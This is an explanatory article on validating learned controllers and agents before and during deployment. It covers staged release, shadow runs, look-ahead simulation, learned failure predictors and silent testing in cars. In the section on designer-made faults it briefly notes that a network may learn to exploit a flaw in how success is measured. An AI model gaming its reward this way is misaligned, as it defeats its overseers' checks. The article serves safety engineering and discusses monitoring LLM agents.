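Developers usually replace a learned component, such as a neural network that guides a robot's grip, because a new version scored better in training, but a better average can hide dangerous changes. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) gives the example of a new grasping skill that succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. Each grasp stays within the force limit, so a monitor that judges single actions raises no alarm. Yet the rate of anomalies rises from 5% to 18%, and the robot's recovery procedure no longer works because it relied on the alignment check.

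To catch such changes, developers can release a component in stages:

1. *Laboratory checks* compare the candidate's description with that of the present version. Does it accept the same inputs, and does it ask for new permissions?
2. In a *sandbox*, the candidate performs standard tasks in isolation while testers add noise, delays and tool failures.
3. A *shadow run* compares the candidate with the version in control on live inputs.
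4. *Limited activation* gives it control under restrictions, for example only in areas without people or only with a supervisor's approval.
5. *Monitoring* looks for signs that the active candidate is getting worse.
6. *Rollback* restores the previous version if it does.

On a website, limited activation can be a canary release, where the new version serves some visitors while the old version serves the rest. Two versions can't split control of one robot arm this way, so the shadow run has to provide more of the evidence before the new version takes control.

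Qin and colleagues tested such a process on a simulated robot arm that could grasp, align and place objects. For each of the three skills they prepared 14 candidates, six good and eight deliberately faulty. Some of the faulty ones took different inputs or required wider permissions. Others moved too aggressively, retried too often or were harder to recover from. The researchers compared three policies: never upgrading, replacing the old version at once, and staged release. The main results come from 15 runs with different random seeds, each with six rounds of upgrades.

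| Average in the last round | No upgrades | Direct replacement | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Attempts that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

An activation is unsafe if the newly active candidate then behaves unsafely. The 60% rate has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, which is what nine runs at 100% and six at zero would produce, so the last upgrade was unsafe in nine of the 15 runs. Direct replacement lets every candidate through, so this rate depends on how many candidates are faulty, and the researchers made 57% of theirs faulty. The experiment shows that staged release can stop faulty candidates, but it doesn't measure how often upgrades go wrong in practice.

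Staged release also lost most of the improvement. It raised the completion rate by only 1.9 points over the original skills, compared with 7.4 points for direct replacement. Qin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their process preserves most of the benefit. The difference in completion rates was not statistically significant ($p = 0.094$), but the researchers consider it a real but modest loss and estimate that confirming it would take 25 to 30 runs. The difference in unsafe activations was statistically significant ($p = 0.003$).

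The first set of checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty candidates and accepted all 18 good ones. The other six faulty candidates had faults just small enough to pass. One kind of fault, for instance, raised the anomaly rate by 0.04 when the alarm threshold was 0.05. Loosening all the thresholds by 10% cut the share of faulty candidates blocked at this stage from 75% to 37.5%, and tightening them by 10% raised it to 100%. No unsafe activations occurred under any of the three settings, because the later stages caught the faulty candidates that passed the first checks.

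In a separate experiment with three sets of operating rules, the process stopped every faulty candidate but also rejected many good ones, from 54% under the loosest rules to 64% under the rules for a workspace shared with people. Qin and colleagues call this the false-accept rate, but it can only refer to good candidates that were rejected, since no faulty ones got through. A developer who loses more than half of the useful upgrades may well be tempted to skip the process.

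### What the shadow run found

Qin and colleagues report that the shadow run contributed 40% of all the regressions detected before activation. They counted detections in five runs and averaged them. In each run, the sandbox produced 24 detections of *policy drift*, in which the candidate moves towards the limits of what the rules allow. It also produced 18 of stalled tasks and 6 of weakened recovery, which makes 48. If those are 60% of the total, the total is 80 and the shadow run added 32:

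$$\frac{32}{48 + 32} = 40\%.$$

Seventeen of these 32 were further cases of policy drift, and 8 were cases of *retry instability*, in which the candidate repeats failed attempts too often or erratically. The other seven or so must have been stalled tasks. Retry instability was the only type of fault the sandbox missed completely. It appeared only when the candidate received observations with the timing of the live task. The sandbox found some cases of policy drift, and the shadow run found others.

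The 40% is a share of detections, not of faulty versions. A single faulty version can cause many detections, since each run had only 24 faulty candidates but about 80 detections. The 40% also leaves out any regression that both stages missed. Qin and colleagues define a separate measure that would reveal those, the share of regressions after activation that had already been visible in the shadow run.

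Removing the shadow run gives a better measure of its value. With all the stages in place, no activation was unsafe. Without the shadow run, 6.2% were unsafe, compared with 10.4% without monitoring and 12.5% without the sandbox. The completion rate hardly changed in each case. By this measure, the shadow run prevented some unsafe activations that the other stages would have let through, but the sandbox prevented about twice as many.

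Qin and colleagues estimated these percentages from records of the full process instead of repeating the experiment without each stage. They recalculated which candidates would have got through if that stage had been missing. They report that repeat runs for two of the cases, including the one without a shadow run, gave results within two points of the estimates, but elsewhere in the paper they list repeat runs of these same cases as work still to do.

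Another weakness is that the same people designed the faults and the checks. A process that looks for wider permissions will find candidates that someone has given wider permissions. Faults that arise in training can be harder to detect. For example, a network may learn to exploit a flaw in how its trainers measure success, and nobody will have written a check for it. Qin and colleagues describe testing with such faults as an important next step.

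### When the live system is itself a simulation

The "live" arm in this experiment existed only in PyBullet, a physics simulator. The researchers added sensor noise, delays and disturbances, so the shadow run included only difficulties they had programmed. They did not test worn motors, differences between individual robots, irregular communication delays or people nearby. Part of the work seems to have used an even simpler set-up, since a complete comparison of the three policies over five rounds took 89 ms, whereas checking a single candidate with the physics simulator took 2 to 5 seconds.

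Rollback is also easier in simulation than on a real robot. Qin and colleagues disturbed upgraded skills after activation and triggered 48 rollbacks per run, and about 80% of them restored safe operation. The PyBullet simulator can instantly return an arm to an earlier state, but a real arm may be holding a glass over the edge of a table when its software is rolled back.

A shadow copy cannot reveal retry instability on its own, because a robot retries when it detects that its last attempt failed, and a shadow copy makes no attempts. If the live version picks up the cup, the shadow copy sees a cup in the gripper, whether or not its own grasp would have worked. To observe its retries, testers have to give it a simulated arm, and Qin and colleagues expect shadow runs on robots to use a parallel simulator. The test then uses real inputs up to the grasp and simulated ones afterwards. Whether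 it reveals the retry faults that would occur on a real robot depends on how well the simulator reproduces a slipping cup.

### Controllers that learn by trial and error

Similar problems arise with controllers trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and training adjusts it to get a higher numerical reward. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses network traffic routing as a running example. Suppose a company wants a learned controller to replace the one that now chooses a link for each stream of data. In a shadow run, the system logs the learned controller's choices beside those of the one in use, along with what happened next.

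Engineers can use this log to see how often the two controllers disagree and in what conditions, and to check the candidate's choices against fixed rules. For example, if one link is already at 90% of its capacity and the candidate would have sent it another 20%, engineers can tell that the choice is bad without carrying it out. But if both links had room to spare, the log records the delay only on the link that the production controller used. Where the controllers differ, the recorded reward comes from the production controller's action, so an engineer who credits it to the candidate is measuring the wrong controller.

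Before a shadow run, engineers turn off any random actions that the candidate takes in order to learn from them. Controllers of this kind often take such actions occasionally, but in a shadow run they only produce meaningless disagreements with the production controller. Engineers also turn off learning so that the candidate doesn't change during the test. If they want to train it on the log later, they must pair each result with the action the production controller took. Otherwise the candidate will wrongly learn that its own choices, which were never carried out, caused the results.

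Controllers with a memory need particular care. A heating controller, for example, may add up past errors so that it can correct a room that stays slightly too cold. In a shadow run, its commands never reach the heater, so the room stays cold however much heat the controller calls for, and the sum keeps growing. If the controller then takes over with that memory intact, its first real command may be full power. Engineers can prevent this by setting the memory to match the production controller's current output just before the switch.

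Large neural networks that handle every step from camera image to movement have no separate skills to replace one at a time. Qin and colleagues argue that developers can still treat each new version of the whole network as a candidate and put it through the same stages. That seems right for the shadow run, which needs only inputs and outputs. The laboratory checks seem harder to apply, because such a network comes with no list of what it may do.

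### Software agents and shared files

A software agent, such as a language model that edits documents and sends messages for someone, changes the files and accounts it works with. Developers can run a candidate agent as a shadow of the live one in two ways, each of which tests something different.

Testers can show the candidate everything the live agent has seen and done so far, ask for its next action, and log the answer without carrying it out. This is safe and takes few resources. If the live agent is about to archive a folder and the candidate would delete it, the difference appears in the log. But the candidate begins every step from the live agent's work, so its own mistakes never accumulate. The test would therefore miss a failure in which the candidate misnames a file in step 3 and can't find it in step 10.

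Alternatively, testers can copy the whole workspace and let the candidate finish the task there. The candidate then has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes, and testers can compare the two finished results. Files are easy to copy, but a bank account or a colleague's inbox is not. Forked programs have the same problem with databases and networks. Testers have to replace the account and the inbox with imitations that accept a payment or answer an email, so the test is only as realistic as the imitations. The candidate must also have no working passwords for the real accounts, since a single duplicate email would make the test visible to outsiders.

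Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version can take different actions on the same task. Before attributing a difference to the candidate, testers can run a duplicate of the live version as the shadow to measure this variation. If the live version disagrees with its duplicate in 15% of steps, a candidate that disagrees in 17% has probably changed little, though the few extra disagreements may still include a serious error, such as deleting a folder.

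## Can a copy run ahead of the live system and give warning in time?

A shadow copy that keeps pace with the live system can reveal a collision only as it happens. To give warning, the copy has to run ahead of the live system, but the sensor data it needs doesn't exist yet. A *look-ahead run* therefore executes a copy of the controller and a model of the surroundings faster than real time, with the model generating the missing data. *Anticipatory testing* uses such runs to find failures before they occur.

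In *Autonomous Real-time Software & Systems Testing*, Fehlmann and Kranich (2017) argued for such tests in systems whose boundaries change during use. When one autonomous car meets another, or several trucks form a platoon, the vehicles become part of a larger system that nobody has tested. Fehlmann and Kranich wanted the effects of this larger system's actions tested before it could carry them out.

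### From the current state to a warning

A look-ahead run has five steps:

1. *Capture the state.* The system records its own position and speed and those of everything nearby, along with whatever the controller holds in memory.
2. *Load the state* into a copy of the controller and a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. The copy's commands move only the simulated vehicle.
3. *Run ahead* to a chosen horizon, such as 10 seconds from now. At each simulated moment, the model works out what the sensors would measure, the copy computes a command, and the model moves everything accordingly.
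4. *Check* the simulated path for violations, such as coming too close to a person.
5. *Respond.* If there is a violation, the live system can warn someone, choose another plan or stop. Otherwise it discards the run and starts again from a fresh state.

Running the copy ahead is a closed-loop test because, unlike in an ordinary shadow run, the copy's commands change what it receives next. Control engineers have also long used internal models, but Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, points out that those usually describe only the machine and treat its surroundings as a source of disturbances.

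The rules in step 4 may depend on the past as well as the future. For example, if a robot has picked up a full cup, it must not tilt its hand for the next few seconds. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) presents a logic for such rules. A monitor checks each predicted path against the rules, and the system chooses its next action using only the paths that pass.

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) tested the whole cycle on real robots in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*. A small wheeled robot had to travel along a corridor about two metres long among five others, which drove straight ahead and turned only to avoid obstacles. The researchers counted it as unsafe when another robot came within 22 cm. About twice a second, a computer took the positions of all six robots from a motion-capture system and simulated the robot heading for each of several points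 in the corridor. It penalized every choice that led to an unsafe approach, and the robot took the best of the rest.

In the comparison runs, the same robot drove straight for the far end and relied on its infrared sensors to avoid collisions. Over 54 runs of each kind, looking ahead cut the share of time in unsafe situations from 25.2% to 2.0%, but the robot's path was 37% longer and its journey took 61% more time. In 88 purely simulated runs, the unsafe share fell to 0.3%. Winfield (2018) later wrote in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* that the likelihood of an unsafe approach fell to zero, which is roughly true of the simulated runs but not of the real ones.

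The comparison is biased towards the look-ahead robot. The robot it was compared with used infrared sensors with a range of only a few centimetres, so it could not detect the others until they were well inside the 22 cm limit. Some of the improvement must come from detecting the others sooner, and measuring how much would require an experiment with equal sensors. The simulator also contained the exact control code of the other five robots, but a hospital robot has no such code for the people in the corridor.

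The look-ahead process ran beside the robot's controller and influenced its choices, but the controller could work without it. In such a design, if a look-ahead run crashes or finishes late, the robot loses its warning but can still drive.

### Keeping the model up to date

Blum and colleagues threw away each simulation and built the next from new measurements. This was easy because their controllers had no memory, so the same code started from the same positions would behave the same way. A controller that keeps a record of a cyclist now hidden behind a van is harder to copy, because the simulation has to start with that record too.

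Another approach is to keep a model running all the time. *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (2024) describes a robot whose internal simulator normally stays synchronised with its current picture of the environment. To simulate what a person might do next and how it could respond, the robot detaches the simulator, runs it ahead and then synchronises it again.

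A look-ahead run needs a separate copy of the model if changes pass both ways between the model and the live software. Hänsel, Vogel and Giese (2018), in *A Testing Scheme for Self-Adaptive Software Systems with Architectural Runtime Models*, use models with this two-way connection for software that repairs itself. They propose reusing the models and test rules from development alongside the running system. When a component fails, the model changes, and when the repair program changes the model, the software changes too. Trying out a repair on the connected model would therefore carry it out on the live software.

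A *digital twin* is a model of a particular physical system, continuously updated with data from that system. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a robot arm that places objects on a table. It separates the live twin, which uses cameras to track the objects, from simulation branches, which run forward from the twin's state to show what might happen next.

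A twin always lags slightly behind the live system. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) notes that communication problems commonly delay its updates, which makes real-time testing harder. If another car approaches at 20 metres per second and the data is 0.1 seconds old, the look-ahead run starts with that car two metres too far away. If engineers know the delay, they can move the car in the twin forward by the expected distance before the run begins.

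Operators also have to decide when to look ahead. In factories, most systems simulate alternative plans only after a problem has appeared. Aydt, Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Preventive what-if analysis in symbiotic simulation*, start these simulations as soon as a forecast contains a critical condition, and describe a possible use in semiconductor manufacturing. Running the simulations is less worthwhile when the condition is less likely, so they propose a measure, the G-value, for deciding whether to run them.

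### How fast the model has to run

Suppose a failure is $t$ seconds away. Capturing and loading the state takes $c$ seconds. If the model runs $k$ times as fast as real time, it needs $t/k$ seconds to reach the failure. The intervention then takes $b$ seconds. The live system can avert the failure only if all this fits into the time available:

$$c + \frac{t}{k} + b \le t.$$

Collecting the terms in $t$ gives, for $k > 1$,

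$$t \ge \frac{c+b}{1-1/k}.$$

A car at 100 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 55 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 2 seconds, so $b$ is about 2 if the car is heading for a stationary obstacle. With $c = 0.2$, a model that runs at ten times real time can give warning in time to avert collisions that are at least 2.4 seconds, or 68 metres, away. At twice real time, the minimum is 4.4 seconds, or 122 metres. At real time ($k = 1$), the simulated collision never comes before the real one, so no warning is possible.

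Each run simulates only one possible future, but a pedestrian ahead may wait, walk or turn back. Simulating five futures one after another takes five times as long as simulating one, so a model that runs at ten times real time has an effective $k$ of only 2.

| Speed of the model ($k$) | Shortest avertable time, one future | Shortest avertable time, five futures in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never |
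| 2 | 4.4 s | never |
| 5 | 2.8 s | never |
| 10 | 2.4 s | 4.4 s |
| 100 | 2.2 s | 2.3 s |

With a single future, increasing $k$ from 10 to 100 gains only a quarter of a second, because braking still takes 2 seconds. Beyond that point, a faster response helps more than a faster model. With five futures, the same increase gains about two seconds.

The horizon has to be slightly longer than these minimum times. If a new run starts every half second, a failure just beyond one run's horizon will be up to half a second closer when the next run starts. For $k = 10$ and one future, the horizon therefore has to be about 2.9 seconds rather than 2.4.

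Blum and colleagues had plenty of time by this standard. Their simulator ran at about 600 times real time, so it could simulate 30 futures of 10 seconds each in half a second. Even in the worst case, about 9 seconds remained after the first run that included a danger. The robot also moved slowly, at no more than 10 cm a second.

Driving software is much harder to speed up. Suppose the live controller receives a camera image every 100 ms and needs 60 ms to process it. An identical computer can run the copy at no more than $100/60 \approx 1.7$ times real time, even if generating the simulated images takes no time. At that speed, the minimum for the braking car rises to 5.5 seconds. To run the copy faster, engineers need faster hardware or a simplified controller, which may not make the mistake they are looking for.

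The model of the surroundings can also be slow. *Predicting Networks Before They Happen* (2026), on radio links between vehicles, notes that collision avoidance needs forecasts from tens of milliseconds to a few seconds ahead, but detailed simulations may take seconds, minutes or even hours. Zheng (2019) warns in *Real-Time Simulation in Real-Time Systems* that for systems as complex as autonomous vehicles, the cost of just keeping up with real time can be prohibitive.

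Delivery drones have so little time to react that their developers may do without a detailed simulation. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Amazon Prime Air on drones that have to avoid crewed aircraft. A drone can reliably detect such an aircraft only within a kilometre, and it needs several seconds to move far enough out of the way. If the two approach each other at 60 metres per second from 600 metres apart, they meet in ten seconds. The drone therefore uses a formula to calculate their closest approach, on the assumption that the other aircraft will keep its present speed and direction.

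The timing condition applies only when the danger keeps approaching while the computer works. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, simulating 256 one-second futures took 1.14 seconds on a single computing module. Those results would come too late for a cup that is already falling, but a robot holding a cup in its gripper can wait for them. A final check of seven possible placements, each under three sets of physical properties, took 0.55 seconds and was the only check that delayed the placement.

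### Why the forecast gets worse further ahead

Let $e_0$ be the error in another car's measured position, $e_v$ the error in its speed and $e_a$ an acceleration that the model fails to predict. If all three act in the same direction, the error in its predicted position after $h$ seconds is

$$e(h) = e_0 + e_v h + \tfrac{1}{2} e_a h^2.$$

With errors of 0.5 m in position, 0.5 m/s in speed and 1 m/s² in acceleration, the prediction is off by 4.6 metres at 2.4 seconds and by 12.4 metres at 4.4 seconds. A slow model produces its predictions late, so it has to look further ahead to be useful, which makes it less accurate. At 4.4 seconds, more than three quarters of the error comes from unpredicted acceleration, and better sensors would do little to reduce that part.

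Blum and colleagues compared their simulated paths with the real movements of six robots over 489 seconds. The median error grew steadily as the simulations got longer. The researchers thought most of this error came from the motion-capture system, whose coordinates they had accidentally rotated by about 3° relative to the arena. A 3° rotation displaces the end of a one-metre path by about 5 cm, nearly a quarter of a 22 cm safety distance.

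Models can also go wrong because others look ahead too. In a follow-up experiment by Winfield, two robots with the same look-ahead system approached each other, each assuming that the other would stay on course. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the fifth, both turned into each other's way at the same moment, as people sometimes do in a corridor, and had to work out how to pass. They recovered because they moved slowly and repeated their predictions every half second.

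The simplest remedy is a short horizon, since each new run starts from fresh measurements and its errors shrink as the danger gets closer. A short horizon also keeps most plans from looking dangerous. If each further second adds a 5% chance that a simulated plan runs into something, about 95% of plans look dangerous after a minute. Blum and colleagues warn that looking too far ahead would paralyse a robot, because every action eventually seems to lead to danger. They varied the horizon between 7.5 and 15 seconds, lengthening it by half after a safe result and shortening it by a fifth after a dangerous one. But the horizon can't be shorter than the timing condition allows. If forecasts are reliable for only 2 seconds and a warning needs 2.4, a look-ahead run can't dependably prevent the failure.

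Engineers can also simulate several futures with different assumptions. Hu and colleagues do this for objects whose weight, friction and centre of mass a camera can't measure exactly. A stack of boxes may stand under one plausible set of values and topple under another, so the researchers draw many sets and average the outcomes. If a failure occurs in 10% of plausible futures, five random draws have a 59% chance of missing it, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. A 95% chance of finding it takes 29 draws. If a computer runs them one after another, the model must run at more than 29 times real time to give any warning. Running them in parallel avoids the delay but takes computing power that the live system may need.

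A third remedy is to leave a margin for the error. Treating every car as several metres wider than it is will catch more collisions, but it will also flag ordinary oncoming traffic as a threat. Margins work better when engineers know the direction of the error. A drone's cameras measure the direction of an approaching aircraft well but its distance poorly, so most of the error lies along the line of sight. When the drone projects the possible positions forward to the closest approach, they lie near a plane that contains both flight directions. Steering directly away from the most likely position may keep the drone near that plane, so Callari and colleagues steer it at right angles to the plane, away from nearly all the possible positions. In a large set of simulated near-collisions, this reduced risk substantially more than steering away from the most likely position. Both methods assume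 that the other aircraft flies straight, although Callari and colleagues note that patrol helicopters and paramotors at low altitude turn more often than aircraft at cruising height.

### Predicting failure without simulating it

Some predictors skip the simulation. They learn which patterns come before a failure and look for those patterns in the live system's data. The check takes milliseconds, so the $t/k$ term in the timing condition becomes negligible, and a warning is useful whenever the failure is at least $c + b$ seconds away.

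*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) tested such a predictor, Superialist, on simulated drone flights around obstacles. Superialist uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct the control signals of normal flights. The network reconstructs unfamiliar signals badly, so a large error suggests that the drone is hesitating. In the two test sets, the first warning came an average of 50.2 and 42.4 seconds before the drone came within a metre of an obstacle. At best, 74% of warnings were correct and it detected 87% of unsafe cases.

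The long warning times seem to reflect how slowly the drone approached the obstacles. In the first test set, it was on average 3.45 metres from them at the first warning, so it took 50 seconds to get about 2.5 metres closer. That is 5 cm a second, which suggests that it was wavering near the obstacle rather than flying at it. A car that fails to notice a stationary truck doesn't waver like this, so there may be less time for a warning.

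The errors arise mainly because hesitation is an imperfect sign of danger. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, reports that Superialist detected hesitation with a precision of up to 96%. But in the two test sets, only 50% and 74% of hesitant flights became unsafe, so even a perfect detector of hesitation would raise many false alarms. Other drones flew too close to an obstacle without hesitating. A look-ahead run might catch these cases because it examines where the drone is going, regardless of its control signals.

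Requiring two warning signs instead of one reduces false alarms but can delay the warning. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a predictor that checks for unfamiliar camera images and unusually scattered proposed movements. When the predictor required both signs, it caught 91% of failures and raised fewer false alarms than when either sign was enough. Accepting either sign gave earlier warnings and caught more failures, and the paper recommends this setting where a failure could injure someone.

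Other methods assess what the system is about to do. *ReAP* (2026) learns from successful and failed attempts to estimate the risk of a robot's next few movements before it makes them. *ProbGuard* (2025), made for agents based on language models, learns how likely each kind of situation is to lead to another and intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a set limit. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) uses logic instead of learning. In a rover mission, it reported some violations before they happened, once every continuation allowed by its model of the mission led to one. It took 1.84 ms per event. If the model is correct, the violations it predicts are certain, but the method doesn't warn of failures that are merely likely.

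Learned predictors need examples of failure, and collecting those on real machines is dangerous. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) instead collects them in a digital twin, a simulation of the robot's workspace that researchers built from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran about 500 attempts at each task in the twin, about 40% of which failed, and trained a safety predictor on the results. The twin stays in use while the real robot works, and a camera on the robot's wrist provides images to update it.

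Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, use advance simulations to put a limit on missed failures. Test pilots fly manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still unknown. The researchers simulated many versions of an aircraft until they had 50 flights that exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration, and recorded each one's state a quarter of a second before it did so. In flight, the monitor predicts the state a quarter of a second ahead and measures how closely it resembles those 50 failures compared with safe flights. The pilot chooses an acceptable miss rate $\epsilon$, and the monitor sets its alarm threshold using the score in position

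$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

among the $N$ recorded failures. With $N = 50$, the smallest miss rate this can guarantee is $1/51$, or about 2%. Anything stricter would call for a 51st failure.

In tests on 500 simulated flights, repeated with ten different training sets, the share of missed failures stayed below the chosen limit. The guarantee holds only if the real aircraft is a typical member of the simulated family. The quarter-second warning is also very short, since a person needs about that long to react to a light and longer to move the controls. An automatic system could make better use of the warning.

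A *world model*, which lies between a simulator and a pattern detector, is a neural network that predicts what will follow an action, often as video. Robots can use it to compare plans. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can predict that an action will fail. On one set of simulated tasks, a model further trained on the official data rated 80% of 484 failing action sequences as likely successes and 31% of successful sequences as likely failures. Its scores separated the two groups no better than chance.

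Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the training data. If the data include only one action from each starting point, a model can predict the result without learning how a different action would change it. They altered successful demonstrations, for example by making the robot release an object too early, then ran them to see which failed. Training on these cut the share of missed failures to 30%, though three more training runs brought the average to 38%. In the first model trained this way, false alarms rose from 31% to 38%. In tests on a physical arm that moved a cup, the model predicted something closer to success for 33% of failing sequences, down from 90%.

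A low miss rate alone can be misleading. On another set of tasks, the same models missed only 2.5% of failures but also rated 99% of successes as failures, so they did about as well as a monitor that always gives a warning.

The only direct comparison here between projecting paths and learned alarms comes from testing before release. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that searches simulated drives for near misses. It projects where the car and the traffic around it are heading, then slightly alters the most dangerous moments to see whether they end in a collision. This exposed 38% more failures than selecting the moments with SelfOracle, a predictor based on an autoencoder. The result favours projection for finding dangerous situations, but a live system would also have to meet a deadline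 and avoid constant false alarms.

False alarms are a bigger problem in ordinary use, where failures are rarer than in most experiments. Suppose one trip in 1,000 would end in failure, and a predictor catches 87% of these but raises a false alarm on 1% of safe trips. In 100,000 trips, it gives 87 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Slowing down slightly for each warning would be tolerable, but braking hard on a motorway every time could cause more accidents than it prevents. Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate by first running the predictor as a shadow that only logs its warnings, because once a warning makes the car brake, nobody can observe whether the collision would have happened.

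## How does a shadow driving system work in a car?

German researchers call a shadow run in a car *silent testing*, and Tesla calls it *shadow mode*.

*Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, Cheng Wang's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, develops a complete design called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO). The driving function under test controls a virtual car instead of the real car's actuators, which turn the wheels and apply the brakes. Wang, Storms and Winner describe the aim in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (2022) as combining the safety of simulation with the realism of road tests.

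### One image, two drivers

Suppose a person is driving through a city at 50 km/h while a candidate version runs in the background. A van has stopped ahead and partly blocks the lane. The camera records an image, and the car stores it with a timestamp and the current speed, steering angle and pedal positions.

The candidate software works from the camera image, usually in four stages. An engineer quoted by Su Qingtao in an undated article for the Chinese outlet 42HOW names them as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns the image into a list of objects, such as a van 40 metres ahead and a cyclist beside it. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning chooses a path around them, and control converts that path into a steering angle and a braking force.

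These last two numbers would normally go to the actuators, but in a silent test they go to a mathematical model of the car, which calculates where the virtual car would be a moment later. Wang stresses that the two drivers decide at the same time and independently. This independence can easily be lost by accident if the candidate can read the real car's current steering angle, because a neural network may do well simply by repeating it. Engineers should give it the virtual car's angle instead.

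After a few seconds the real and virtual cars may be in different places, so the real sensors measure distances from the wrong position. Wang converts the measurements and gives each virtual car a limited *lifetime*, starting new ones at an interval he calls the *birth cycle*. The ratio of lifetime to birth cycle determines the computing load. With a lifetime of six seconds and a birth cycle of two seconds, three virtual cars are always running. They can share one perception stage because they all use the same images, but each needs its own planning and control.

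### Measuring the difference

The system uses a *comparator* to measure how far the two drivers differ. Simply subtracting one command from the other at each moment produces many false disagreements, because people and computers react at different speeds. If the candidate starts to brake for the van at 3 m/s² and the person does the same 0.6 seconds later, subtraction gives a difference of 3 m/s² for 0.6 seconds, although both drivers made the same decision.

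A comparator can allow for this by searching a short window of time for a matching action. Let $a_s(t)$ be the acceleration the shadow copy commands at time $t$, $a_l(t)$ the acceleration of the real car and $w$ the permitted delay. The difference is then

$$d(t) = \min_{|s| \le w} \left| a_l(t+s) - a_s(t) \right|.$$

The late braking in the example counts as agreement when $w$ is one second. If the person brakes 1.5 seconds after the candidate, the comparator reports a difference of 3 m/s².

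The comparator also has to search in the other direction, from each of the person's actions to the candidate's, or it will miss short emergency stops. If the person brakes hard for 1.5 seconds and the candidate never brakes, every two-second window around the candidate's command still contains a moment when the person wasn't braking, so $d$ stays at zero. Any choice of $w$ is a compromise. At 50 km/h a car covers 14 metres in a second, so a comparator that tolerates a one-second delay won't flag a candidate that brakes 14 metres too late.

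### From a difference to a recording

Most differences don't matter, such as one driver keeping slightly further to the left on an empty road. A *trigger* determines which moments the car records, and Wang bases the triggers on a *criticality index*, a number that measures how dangerous the virtual car's situation is.

The simplest measure of this kind is the braking needed to avoid a collision. A car at speed $v$ that is a distance $x$ from a stationary obstacle has to brake at

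$$a = \frac{v^2}{2x}.$$

At 50 km/h and 40 metres from the van, the virtual car can stop in time by braking gently, at 2.4 m/s². At 15 metres it needs 6.4 m/s², close to an emergency stop. It could also steer around the van if the next lane is free. Moving two metres sideways in the 1.08 seconds it takes to cover those 15 metres requires a sideways acceleration of about 3.4 m/s², so the situation would be less critical than the braking figure suggests. *Verification and validation*, Wang's project page, criticises some existing measures for considering only braking and accelerating, and others for working only on recorded data after the drive. It describes a measure based on acceleration that accounts for several evasive manoeuvres.

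Danger to the virtual car is one of many possible triggers for recording. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) sorts the triggers that examine only the incoming data into three types and places shadow mode in the third.

| Type of trigger | What sets it off | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | A signal meets a fixed condition | A crash recorder reacts when a measurement passes a threshold |
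| Semantic | A model recognises something that a person could name | An image matches a written description |
| Error-based | Observed behaviour deviates from expected behaviour | On-board diagnostics report a fault, or the shadow copy and the driver disagree |

Other triggers also depend on what data the developer has already collected. A car's first recording of a disagreement at an unusual roundabout may be valuable, but the thousandth adds almost nothing. Reis and colleagues therefore want the vehicle to score each moment based on both the moment itself and the existing data.

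When a trigger fires, the events that led to the disagreement are already over, so the car has to record continuously to capture them. It does this with a *ring buffer*, a block of memory in which new data overwrites the oldest. Suppose the camera takes 25 images a second and the buffer has 375 slots, enough for 15 seconds. Image 376 then replaces image 1, and so on. If a trigger fires, the car keeps recording for five more seconds and then copies the whole buffer to permanent storage. The copy covers the ten seconds before the trigger and the five after it. During the copying, the car records to a second buffer so that new images don't overwrite the old ones.

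The five extra seconds also give the comparator time to confirm a disagreement. If the permitted delay is one second, it can't do so until one second after the candidate's command. It then marks the time of the command as the event, and the buffer still holds the data leading up to it.

The buffer's contents matter as much as its length. The seven cameras in the earlier example produce two gigabytes a second, so 15 seconds of uncompressed images take up 30 gigabytes. Compressing them to a hundredth of that size leaves 300 megabytes. If 100,000 cars each send one such recording a day, the developer receives 30 terabytes. The candidate's list of objects would fit into less than a megabyte, but it would omit any cyclist the candidate failed to detect. Engineers need the images to discover such a mistake, and strong compression may remove the faint detail that caused it.

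### Who drives the real car

In Wang's design, the driver in charge can be a person, an automated predecessor of the system under test, or a "representative" system. The thesis's German summary calls the last of these a *Stellvertretersystem*, or stand-in system.

When a person drives, the test can run wherever people drive, including on roads where no automated system may operate. Wang and colleagues therefore expect tests in customers' cars to go faster. However, a person supplies only steering and pedal movements, so the comparator can detect that the driver didn't brake for a van, but not whether the driver had noticed it.

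An earlier version of the software supplies much more to compare, because it produces its own list of objects, predictions and planned path. These are often in the same format as the candidate's, so the comparator can check each stage separately. If both versions detect the cyclist but only the candidate predicts a sudden turn, the difference began in the prediction stage. However, the test runs only where customers are allowed to use the earlier version and choose to switch it on.

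Engineers can test a system that has no predecessor by having a stand-in drive the car. For example, a motorway assistant that keeps its lane and distance could drive while a much more advanced system runs in the background without controlling the car. The advanced system then encounters only the situations the assistant drives in, so it isn't tested at crossroads if the car stays on the motorway.

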